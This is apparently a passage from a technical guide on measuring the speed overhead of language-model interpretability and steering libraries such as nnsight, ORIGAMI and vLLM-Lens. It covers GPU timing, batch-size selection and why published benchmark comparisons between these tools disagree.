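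Ferrara tests the head-patching code on small artificial tensors to confirm that a hook changes only its own head and runs only in prefill. If a sparse autoencoder's weights file is missing, the software stops with an error instead of continuing without the intervention. Despite these checks, Qwen3-14B gave a usable answer in only 5 of 384 trials, because a 128-token limit cut off its reasoning before it reached an answer. Short limits make experiments faster, but they can cause this kind of failure, so the share of usable answers is worth reporting for every condition.

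Blum and colleagues checked that ORIGAMI without steering gives the same tokens as plain vLLM. This test is useful, but it can miss small errors in the logits because they often leave the top token unchanged. For models without a published steering vector, the researchers used random vectors, which are enough to measure speed but not to test whether steering has the intended effect.

### Timing GPU work

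A Python function can return while the GPU still has kernels in its queue. In the GPT-2 test with 16 rows, a clock that stopped at that point could have made the model look almost three times as fast as it was. The program has to wait for the GPU before it reads the clock:

```
for _ in range(10):
    run()                       # warm-up, not timed
torch.cuda.synchronize()
start = time.perf_counter()
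for _ in range(50):
    run()
torch.cuda.synchronize()
seconds = (time.perf_counter() - start) / 50
```

The warm-up matters because the first runs may include compiling the model, recording CUDA graphs and reserving memory. Blum and colleagues discarded three runs and averaged the next seven. Yu and colleagues sent 50 warm-up requests to each server and took the median of five runs for single steps.

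A researcher can see where the time goes by timing the model without hooks, the model with hooks that do nothing, and the full experiment. If most of the slowdown appears with the empty hooks, the model is probably no longer running as compiled code or from a CUDA graph. If most of it appears only in the full experiment, the researcher should look at the copying and the extra arithmetic.

Speed differences of a percent or two may not come from the hooks. Blum and colleagues found that Qwen3 ran slightly faster with some interventions than without any, and traced this to a change in how data was aligned in memory. They also measured a 98% lower time to first token for TransformerLens than for vLLM, but warn that the two figures are not comparable. Their test sent all 250 requests at once, so vLLM's figure probably includes time that requests spent in a queue.

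### Choosing a batch size

The developers of vLLM-Lens halved the batch size until the run fitted in memory, which takes only a few lines of code:

```
size = 512
while size > 0:
    fits = True
    try:
        run(longest_prompts, size)
    except torch.cuda.OutOfMemoryError:
        fits = False
    if fits:
        break
    torch.cuda.empty_cache()
    size //= 2
```

The trial should use the longest prompts and include everything the experiment does, such as saving activations or running a backward pass. The clean-up comes after the `except` block because the error object keeps the failed run's tensors in memory until that block ends.

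If 500 rows would fit, the loop stops at 256. That often doesn't matter, since GPT-2 XL gains little speed beyond about 26 rows of 100 tokens. A researcher can time a few smaller sizes and choose the smallest one that reaches nearly the full speed. Decode usually benefits from larger batches, so it may be worth trying sizes between the largest that fit and the one that failed.

The batch size should stay the same for the whole experiment, because changing it changes the rounding. If the last batch is short, the researcher can fill it with unpatched copies of a prompt and ignore their scores.

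### Why published figures disagree

Published measurements of *nnsight* range from tens of percent slower than the baseline to more than ten times slower than a rival.

| Who measured it | Compared with | Result for nnsight |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, who built DMI-Lib | Hugging Face without capture | 21–57% more time with few hooks, 54–71% with many |
| Blum and colleagues, who built ORIGAMI | vLLM with CUDA graphs | 154% more time per token |
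| The developers of vLLM-Lens | vLLM-Lens | 10.6 times slower |

The baseline explains much of the gap. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B took about 77 milliseconds per decode step in a Hugging Face batch job, but only 4.5 milliseconds per token on a lightly loaded vLLM server. A library that added 30 milliseconds to each step would increase the time by 39% over the first baseline and 667% over the second. The batch sizes also differ, so this is only an illustration of how a slow baseline can make a tool's overhead look small.

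Published tests also differ in their models and tasks. The vLLM-Lens test used the much larger OPT-30B and an older version of nnsight. Which method is faster can also depend on the phase of generation. In the per-step test of DMI-Lib, Hugging Face's built-in output was slower in prefill than DMI-Lib without its GPU staging area, but faster in decode, so it is better for long answers and worse for long prompts.

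Two measures from the same experiment can also give different impressions of speed. When Blum and colleagues steered one layer with nnsight, throughput fell much more than the time per token would suggest. Throughput is the more relevant measure for someone who needs 10,000 answers, and time per token for someone waiting for a single answer.

Some papers compare overheads instead of total times, which gives much larger ratios. Yu and colleagues report that DMI-Lib reduces overhead by 2 to 15 times. With few hooks, it added 1.9% on average and the best alternative added 29.1%, a 15-fold difference. But the whole job takes only 21% less time, because the total falls from 1.291 to 1.019 times the time without overhead. ORIGAMI's overhead for steering one layer is over 100 times smaller than nnsight's (1.2% compared with 154%), but its total time per token is only 2.5 times shorter.

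Each row of the table comes from people who built a competing tool. This can bias the comparison even if they tried to be fair, because developers know the best settings for their own software and may miss them in someone else's. *nnsight*'s developers chose to time a patched forward pass on 32 sentences, a test that hides most differences between libraries. A researcher choosing a tool will learn more from timing 50 patches or answers from the planned experiment in each candidate, at the batch size the experiment will use.
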